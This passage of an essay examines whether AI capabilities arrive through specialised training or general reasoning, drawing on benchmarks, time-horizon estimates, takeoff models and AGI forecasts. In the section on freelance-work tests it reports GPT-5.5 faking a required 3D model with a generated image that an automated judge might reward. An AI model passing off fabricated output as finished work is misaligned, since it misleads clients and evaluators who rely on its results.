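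The Chinese company Moonshot made a similar choice when it openly aimed the training of Kimi K3 at agentic benchmarks, as Kaliaperumal notes. *JFinBench* (2026) tested models in a field outside such priorities, using 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams. Open models remained well behind GPT-6 Astra, although Moonshot reports that its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Astra on a test of agentic programming. *JFinBench* suggests that open models have nearly caught up in the fields that developers prioritise, but not in specialised ones like Japanese finance.

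New exam questions make it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but they don't remove the effect of practising on thousands of similar questions. Opus 5's uneven results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness may also reflect that effect.

### Outdated opponents

Specialised models are often compared with out-of-date general ones. A research team may spend a year collecting data, training a model and publishing the results, and by then the general models have changed. The comparison can also be unfair because one system gets more help than the other, as with the multi-stage diagnosis agent discussed earlier. Bayeshi and colleagues report that the agent's staged approach can correct some of the frontier models' failures.

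The same problem can make specialisation look worse than it is. The financial models in He and colleagues' study started from an older general model, so their poor results partly reflect its weaknesses. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, apart from MedGemma-27B, which often came second. Its authors warn that this result isn't evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in age, design and amount of training.

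A fairer test compares each specialised model with the general model it came from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this for seven medical language models, choosing prompts to suit each model and allowing for chance. With three examples in the prompt, the medical versions won 12.4% of the comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. Only two of the seven won more often than they lost. These models are old, and the tests covered medical knowledge rather than narrow tasks like sorting a hospital's messages, where specialised training seems to help more.

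Outsiders can't easily repeat this test on the best models, because companies don't release their weights. OpenAI's legal assistant is one of the few recent cases where the same frontier model was tested with and without specialised preparation. But that preparation consisted of a search index and instructions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of further legal training.

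## The order in which capabilities arrive

Each account of how AI systems get their skills implies an order in which those systems will take over work. Outsiders can check that order fairly easily, because they can see which tasks AI does well in a given year even if they don't know how a lab trained its models.

### Three predicted orders

If developers automated most work with specialised systems, they would start with common tasks, because a task is worth automating once it passes its break-even volume. Tasks with plentiful data and easily checked results would also be automated earlier, because their systems cost less to build. If the cost of building a system halves every year, and two tasks save the same amount per use, a task with a thousandth of the volume becomes worth automating about ten years later. Automation would spread slowly from insurance claims and customer complaints to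 rarer tasks, and work that depends on local context, like the biologist's slides, would come last.

If automation comes through general reasoning, a model can do a task once it reaches the level of ability the task requires, whether a million people do that task or only ten. Many tasks probably require similar levels of ability, so models should become able to do them at around the same time. For example, if models' time horizons double every four months, tasks that take a person anywhere from a working day to a working week would all become feasible within about nine months of each other.

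If models mostly gain skills one at a time, the order depends on what laboratories choose to train. Volume and ease of checking influence these choices, as do the budgets of particular customers, the benchmarks that competitors advertise, and what the laboratories' own staff find useful. Scores in a chosen field would jump from one model to the next, while scores in neglected fields would rise slowly.

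Programming is common, well documented and easy to test, and laboratories have every reason to train it, so all three accounts predict that it would come early. Rare tasks that are easy to check are more informative. Few people do research mathematics, yet general models have made some of their most impressive progress there. Few people write software exploits either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, tested without its usual safeguards, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another such test it scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%. (OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests, and notes a concern that models may have seen some of the flaws before.)

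If volume determined the order, both fields should have come much later. Their early progress fits the other two accounts better, but doesn't show which of them is right.

### Why checkable work came first

The usual explanation for the early progress in code and mathematics is that people can check the results. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

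- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Someone can check a solution in seconds.
- They can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- They can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. By contrast, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or tests for a program. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years.

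As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker than it sounds. As he also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so most benchmarks would be easy to check whether or not AI had solved them. The better evidence is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that someone in the 1980s predicting which jobs computers would change should have asked which tasks people could specify exactly, such as typing and bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks the best question is which tasks people can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise from other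 tasks. He expects creative and strategic work to lag for this reason, along with tasks that combine common sense with knowledge of a particular situation.

Karpathy later said that models' uneven abilities depend on "training attention" as well as verifiability, according to a summary of his views that MarketNews reposted in 2026. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Dubach's example is the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to what OpenAI put in the training data.

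Looking at which fields developers focus on in training helps to distinguish between the accounts. Open models lag on the Japanese financial exams in *JFinBench* even though the exams have answer keys, so verifiability alone doesn't explain the lag. It makes more sense if models become good at a field only after developers choose to train them for it.

Verifiability can also change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable. Other tasks may now seem impossible to check for the same reason.

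This probably won't help with every kind of work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that strategic decisions can take a long time to show results, and that those results are hard to trace to a particular decision. Better models won't shorten the time a five-year plan takes to produce results.

### How far apart the fields are

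METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated how far AI had advanced in different kinds of work. METR had previously measured time horizons mainly on software and research tasks. For this comparison, it took published scores from nine benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks take people. It assumed that success depends on how a task's length t compares with the model's 50% time horizon h. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the formula is

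chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6, the average in its earlier work. At that value, a model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed on about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 14% of 800-minute tasks.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
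| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

The models have improved a great deal since then, so the differences between fields are now more useful than the horizons themselves. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate for computer use.

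The delay in computer use had little to do with how difficult people find the work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that people typically spent under two minutes on each task in one computer-use set and got about 73% right, while the best AI systems of the time got a little over 40%. The same generation of systems could find information in texts that would take a person days to read. METR suggests that poor tools may be partly responsible, because more than 75% of a sample of failures on one benchmark involved clicking in the wrong place.

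Computer use improved about as fast as programming, as we'd expect if a common ability was improving both. But laboratories were buying practice environments for computer use by 2025, so separate training could have produced the same trend. METR's estimates are also rough, because many of the benchmarks had no measurements of human time. One researcher timed himself on mathematics problems to fill a gap. METR adds that benchmarks may over-represent fields that are about to improve, and that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks test.

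### Tests based on paid work

Researchers have since built tests from a wider range of jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations that people do mostly on computers, drawn from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company must prepare a quote for a client from a price list and international standards. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

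For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. A comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

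Models were therefore approaching professional quality in many occupations at about the same time, as the general-reasoning account predicts. Some improvements also applied to all the occupations at once. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work and inspect the layout of its files, experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. However, most of the tasks involve research and writing, and the output is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Training a model to make good spreadsheets would improve its results in accounting, property management and many other occupations, so success across the 44 occupations doesn't require a separate skill for each.

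*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, the test has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took people over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. One client wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted a 3D model of a ring with a different stone. Scale Labs, which helped create the test, says that three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's work and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

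Brand and Burnham compared these two tests with APEX-Agents, a set of investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks made to be difficult for models.

| Test | Average time for a person | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

The tests have different standards of success, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But AI models did much worse at two-hour tasks with a cluttered set of files than at seven-hour tasks where the user supplied only the material needed. The freelance projects were harder still, probably because they involve a lot of images, sound and 3D models.

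Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. People had judged only 218 of the model's projects, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 was next with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

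Better harnesses probably account for some of the increase. In the first evaluations, models had one hour per project and little useful software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and another agent that criticised their work. But Brand and Burnham say the testers had already greatly improved the harness when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, so better models probably explain much of the later rise.

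The score went from 4% to 41% in about nine months, across work as different as editing sound and writing reports. This looks more like AI becoming able to do many tasks at around the same time than a slow spread from common tasks to rare ones. But Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI did best at sound, images, reports and organising data, and worst at projects where many files had to match, such as a house plan with a 3D model. Programming projects also often failed, which is surprising if code is supposed to come first, although a client's brief for a game or website may specify much less than a bug report with tests.

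The results also conflict with Ngo's expectation that AI will take over short tasks before long ones. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Digital art might take a person hours and a model minutes, but models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So how long a task takes people may be a good guide to its difficulty for AI within programming, but a poor one across all remote work.

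People still have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to match human decisions on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.25% that human judges gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still weak at using that kind of software. Laboratories that want to train models for such work have the same problem, because an unreliable judge would reward the fake.

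### Why success on tasks doesn't add up to a job

A model that matches professionals on 74% of tasks can't replace 74% of professionals, partly because somebody has to find out which results are good. Suppose a task takes a worker t hours. She gives it to a model, spends c hours checking the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is

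c + (1 − p)t

which is less than t only if p is greater than c/t.

For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a 74% success rate, the worker spends an average of 2.8 hours, which is a large saving, though she still handles every task. For a two-hour task with an hour of checking and a 25% success rate, she spends an average of 2.5 hours, longer than the task would take without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements for GDPval and also found that models could save experts time and money.

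The tasks in these tests are also easier to hand over than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, and an employee who knows it well might be much faster. Most jobs involve other people and have results that software can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to colleagues. The models they tested did worse when the instructions contained less context.

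The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* distinguishes tasks from goals. For example, a lawyer changes the whole plan when a client who was about to settle a case decides to go to court. The article reports that models completed 78% of legal tasks and 64% of consulting and finance tasks on an earlier version of APEX, where the steps were fixed. When agents had to work across several programs and sets of files, the best succeeded about 25% of the time. Agents most often failed by losing track of the task as they changed the files.

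Anthropic tried a small version of Ngo's AI chief executive when it let Claude run a vending machine in its office, with the ability to set prices, order stock and answer customers. Employees persuaded Claude to stock tungsten cubes and to give discounts to anyone who claimed to have a code. The shop lost money for months and became profitable only after Anthropic added a second copy of Claude as its chief executive, though that copy still allowed too many refunds. At the time, similar models could already answer difficult questions about business.

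This is some evidence for Patel's view that context is the main obstacle. If models could learn a new role as easily as they answer unfamiliar questions, they should have been able to run a small shop much sooner. But general models have improved since the experiment, and the shop was an unusually hard place to learn because its customers enjoyed tricking the manager.

Work can also change as AI takes over parts of it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. At least some clients seem to be changing the kind of human work they buy rather than buying less.

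### Ngo's forecast about driving

Ngo predicted in 2020 that task-based training would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before general methods did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment "with promising early safety records", while robots in general still struggle in unstructured environments. These vehicles use systems that companies built for driving, so Ngo seems to have been right about which approach would succeed at driving first.

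It is less clear that the cars are superhuman. To show that, researchers would have to compare their crashes with those of human drivers on the same roads in the same conditions. Even a car that is safer in sunny cities may be unable to drive through a snowstorm. METR couldn't calculate a time horizon for Waymo, probably the leading company, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. For Tesla, METR used drivers' reports of how often they had to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, a car that averages 100 minutes between them has a 50% time horizon of about 69 minutes. Drivers may use the system mostly where they expect it to work, which would make it look better than it is.

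Tesla's horizon doubled only about every 20 months, although the company has a huge amount of driving data. The likely reason is that self-driving cars have to be very reliable, and all three predicted orders leave out how reliable a system has to be. A report-writing model that fails half the time can still be useful because someone can throw away the bad reports, but a car that needs rescuing on half of its hour-long trips can't drive unsupervised. Automation may therefore come late to work where people can't catch mistakes in time, even if that work is common and has plenty of data.

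The forecast may also become harder to judge. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general model Gemini. If such systems end up in ordinary cars, they will be specialised in use but will rely partly on skills learned from non-driving data. In Ngo's other examples (medicine, law and mathematics), general models have since done much better than he seems to have expected.

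### AI research or the wider economy first?

Another dispute is whether AI will automate AI research before it automates much other work. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes one path, the "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. On another path, the "turbocharged economy", AI takes on increasingly large tasks in many industries, people adapt, and rapid self-improvement begins only later. Forethought cites an Epoch AI article as arguing for roughly the second sequence.

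The title *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a claim about value rather than timing. That claim could be true even if laboratories automated their own research first, because researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. An argument about timing also needs the premise that research requires a wide range of abilities. An AI researcher chooses questions, persuades colleagues to spend scarce computation on them, notices when a result looks wrong and decides when to give up. A system that could do all of this could probably do most other office jobs too, and companies would have started using it, or its less capable predecessors, before research was automated.

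The laboratories expect to automate research relatively early. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2025 that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher. Some experts AISI interviewed also thought that AI systems that assist with or automate AI research were one of the most likely routes to AGI. This is a reasonable expectation because much of the work is programming, and software can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. The laboratories also have records of their own work and don't have to win over an outside customer. By contrast, a hospital that wants AI to schedule appointments has to get permission to share patients' data, however good the AI is.

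But the same experts mostly agreed that current systems fail to produce original insights of scientific value. Agents asked to write scientific papers have generally recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. It is also hard to check quickly whether a research question is worth asking, so by Wei's argument AI should automate this part of the job later than the parts that are easy to check.

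The gap between automating research and automating other work depends on how models get their skills. If models rely mainly on general reasoning, one that can do research should be able to do many other jobs soon afterwards, and slow adoption would be the main reason for any delay. If laboratories train skills one at a time, they could automate much of their own work years before anyone builds training environments for insurance or local government. On Drexler's account, AI would take over small pieces of research and other work at the same time, and neither would clearly come first. Forethought also expects the changes to overlap.

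I would guess that AI will automate the programming and routine testing in AI research before most office work, but that it won't automate the choice of research questions that early.

### Changing the order on purpose

Forethought argues that people can influence this order as well as predict it. It considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous, because society would face extremely capable AI without the help that earlier changes might have provided. It would like the first capabilities to be ones that help people forecast, find reliable information and coordinate. Funders could invest in those technologies ahead of others, or help institutions adopt them sooner. Forethought adds that only people today can work on the earliest changes, whereas later problems may get much more attention, including from AI systems.

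How well this would work again depends on where models' skills come from. If they come from training in particular fields, a funder could pay for environments that laboratories have neglected. Forecasting would be a fairly good candidate, because a model can practise on questions whose answers are known to the grader but not to the model. At the prices in the earlier example of an office program, a good set of tasks might cost a few million dollars. That is little compared with what laboratories spend on environments, but it could make a large difference in a field where they spend almost nothing. Dubach similarly argues that a business founder who builds a verifiable environment in a field that laboratories aren't focusing on can fine-tune a model to do very well there.

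If specialised systems do most of the cognitive work, funders could pay for useful ones that have too few users to attract a company. Funders would have less influence if improving a general ability improves every capability at once. They could still speed up adoption, but training a model to forecast better might also make it better at AI research, which Forethought would prefer to come later. Limited transfer of the kind Cheng and colleagues found would make the order in which capabilities arrive easier to control.

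## What each route implies for the date of general intelligence

AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, including the kinds that are automated last. One way to estimate when it will arrive is to ask how far each field of AI has come and how fast it is moving. Hanson tried this in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*, about 20 years after working as an AI researcher.

He guessed that the part of AI he knew best, reasoning with probabilities, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans of the field roughly agreed. If a field covers a share p of the distance in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, the whole distance takes

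20 ÷ p

years, which is 400 years at 5% and 200 years at 10%. In the post, Hanson said only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. He gave the figure of two to four centuries in a later book.

Hanson kept asking experts he met at conferences and talks until 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, he surveyed about 15 people, and their median answer implied human-level AI in 2392. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers by field. The last column below shows how much longer some of those fields would take at the same pace.

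| Field | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, such as making timetables | 2013 | Past human level before the 20 years began | 0 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | About 1% | About 2,000 |

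A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers received 107 usable answers to a similar question, with a median implied date of 2056. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 2044, while answers from those with at least 20 years implied 2162, though only eight people were in that group. AI Impacts suggests that much of the progress was recent, so newer researchers had seen a faster average pace.

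AI Impacts got these dates by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. The dates are too early if each kind of work needs its own system, because human-level AI would then not arrive until nearly the slowest field reached that level. But if one general ability improves every field, the fields' separate histories may be of little use in predicting the date.

### Why the straight line failed

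Critics of Hanson's method point out that the computation available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold during those 20 years. Anyone who extends the same pace for 372 years is also assuming that this growth continues, which would multiply computation by

1000^(372/20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

A more careful calculation, using economic growth and the falling price of computation, gives about 10⁵³. Critics consider both figures absurd because they would allow far more computation than evolution needed to produce human intelligence. They conclude that experts' estimates of progress must speed up as a field gets closer to the goal.

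Savings work in a similar way. If someone invests $1,000 at 10% a year, it takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to a million. At the average pace of those years, the remaining $900,000 would take another 435 years, but with compounding it takes only 24.

This objection assumes that computation was the main obstacle. Hanson's defenders could reply that researchers in 2012 wouldn't have known how to build a human-level system even with unlimited computing power. That reply has become less convincing as larger models trained by fairly simple methods have gained many abilities.

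At the pace in the table, natural language processing would reach human level in about 2093, which now looks far too late. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a system that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true and 7.9% relevant to an important event. By early 2026, general models could match professionals on most of the tasks in GDPval. The experts may have been better at ranking fields than at predicting when they would reach human level. In 2014, one said that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in 20 years, and robots still lag behind language models.

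Hanson's claim was about current rates of progress, so acceleration doesn't make his arithmetic wrong. But one kind of model improved many fields at once, and an expert would have had trouble predicting that from the history of any one field.

### An example with ten kinds of work

Suppose cognitive work consists of ten families of tasks. One team could automate the easiest in one year, the next in two, and so on up to ten years for the hardest, for a total of 55 years of work. Each family can have only one team working on it at a time.

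Two teams that divide the work as evenly as possible finish in 28 years. Ten teams take one family each and finish when the hardest family is done, after 10 years.

Now suppose that the four-year family is AI research and automating it triples the speed of all the remaining work. In year 4, the team on the hardest family still has six years of work left, which now takes two, so all ten teams finish by year 6. Two teams would finish in year 12 if one of them started with AI research.

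If progress comes from general reasoning instead, a single scale of ability covers all ten families. If each threshold is five points above the last, the hardest family is 45 points above the easiest. A model whose ability rises by 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of Epoch AI's capabilities index, could then do all ten within three years of being able to do the first.

The teams' time runs from when they begin work, but the three years run from when a general model can already do one family of tasks. Getting that far could take a decade. General reasoning therefore wouldn't necessarily produce AGI sooner, but it would leave much less time between the first major success and the last.

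With two teams, the result depends mostly on the total amount of work and the number of people doing it. With ten, it depends only on the hardest family, so halving the work on the other nine changes nothing. The six-year result also requires that AI research comes early and speeds up the hardest family. If research were the nine-year family instead, the ten teams would save only eight months. If it sped up everything except the ten-year family, they would save no time.

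The three-year result assumes that all ten families depend on the same ability and that their thresholds are close together. If one family, perhaps running a company, needed 150 points more than the easiest, the gap would be ten years. Cheng and colleagues found that training in one field helped little with less familiar ones, which is a reason to doubt that a single scale is enough.

### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100%

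Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates this kind of gap for the real economy. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI.

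He measures the distance in effective compute, which for the largest training run is

quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling any of the three doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, but he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times as much is plausible.

If people increase effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about three), crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Davidson then built a more detailed simulation, in which modelling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years, and adding AI's help with research and the wider economy reduced it to five. When he also allowed for uncertainty about the inputs, the median fell to about three years, and 80% of the results were between 0.8 and 12.5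 years. The median fell partly because the gap can't be huge if AGI turns out to need little compute to train.

The same measure applies to the ten families if they are equally valuable. Going from 20% to 100% takes eight years with ten teams, or four if AI research speeds up the rest. It takes two years and eight months with one general ability.

Davidson's definition of full automation allows for many narrow systems working together, and he says his model fits this better than a single general system. However, he leaves out data and practice environments, which may be the main costs of building specialised systems. A classifier for hospital messages needs somebody to collect and label those messages, but it doesn't need 10,000 times as much computation as a classifier for customer complaints. On the specialised route, the gap in computation could therefore be tiny while the gap in time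 lasts decades, because there are so many tasks.

If general models mostly gain skills one at a time, the number of practice environments may also matter more than computation. At the earlier estimate of $2 million a skill, 10,000 skills would take 20 years to fund at $1 billion a year. A laboratory could spend faster if it expected to earn the money back, but it couldn't expect that from skills as local as the biologist's.

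On the general reasoning route, the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them could be small or large. If most office jobs require similar abilities, the last 80% of tasks might need only ten times as much effective compute as the first 20%, which would take two years at Davidson's starting pace. But current models may have started with the tasks that need little generalisation. Learning an unfamiliar job from a few corrections could require much more, in which case even a general model would take a long time to get from 20% to 100%.

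### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is about an automated coder, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports the group's November forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

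The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes a newer forecast by Patel that uses a higher standard than his 2025 definition. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation.

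| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Patel | AGI, able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | In the next decade or two |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project update | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
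| November 2026 | AI Futures group, reported by Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures group, reported by Mowshowitz | All white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Patel, quoted by The Long Game | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Erdil, reported by Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

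Programming is unusually easy to automate, so an automated coder could arrive 20 years before AGI. The mid-2028 forecast for the coder therefore doesn't by itself contradict the panel's 2050 date for AGI. AGI would follow the coder within a year or so only if the coder sped up the discovery of everything else AGI needs.

The AI Futures forecasters also use a simple method to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They take u, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI's help, and assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The forecast covers only one kind of work and relies on estimates of engineers' productivity that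 are hard to verify.

Small differences in a survey question's wording can greatly change the forecast date. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a successor to the 2016 survey, with 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come 69 years after the first. People may picture separate, testable pieces of work when asked about tasks, but remember the judgement and local knowledge involved when asked about whole jobs.

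The panel gave its forecasts in April and May 2026, while the AI Futures group made its November update after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people have overreacted. He thinks anyone who had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying should have updated months earlier.

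People who agree about the evidence can still differ on the timing. Patel reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects faster progress than Erdil. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

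### Could narrow skill at AI research be enough?

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that laboratories train models in one skill at a time, but think that one of those skills could produce the rest. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Laboratories train a model to be extremely good at AI research, even if it learns other jobs poorly.
2. They run a million copies of it.
3. The copies discover how to build a system that learns from experience as efficiently as a person.
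4. That system learns the remaining jobs at work.

If this shortcut works, nobody has to build a training pipeline for macrophages. The date of AGI then depends mostly on when AI can automate AI research and how long the discovery in step 3 takes.

In December 2025, Patel called this shortcut "super implausible" and compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He said people had been trying to solve the problem for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would do better. He added that laboratories don't act as if they expect the shortcut to work, because an automated researcher wouldn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

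The point about slides is fairly weak, because laboratories also need products to sell.

A reply to his main objection is that designers don't need the ability they are trying to create. Chess programmers can build engines that play far better than they do, and evolution produced human learning without being able to learn like a person. But the automated researchers do need some way to tell which designs learn better. Counting the examples each design needs to learn unfamiliar tasks would give a score that models could practise against. Finding out whether a system still learns well after six months in an accounts department would take much longer, so the researchers might find designs that do well on the quick test but badly at work.

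Patel has since become more confident that AI research can produce superintelligence soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects it by 2030, with AI helping to build better AI. He still thinks current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. So one can agree with him about what models lack and still expect them to help fix it.

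### How strong the feedback is

The shortcut argument also depends on AI contributing enough to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

Better algorithms allow developers to train a more capable model with the same computation. That model then helps them find further improvements. Let a be the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, b the effect of a model's capability on that rate, and c the effect of better algorithms on capability. Progress in algorithms accelerates without more people or chips if

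a + b × c > 1

For example, suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.7, so the growth rate falls over time unless the laboratory adds more researchers or computation. In most industries, the direct effect has been well below 1, because useful ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% increase per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, while 15% would multiply it by about 4. The researchers describe the calculation as rough and think the effect has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

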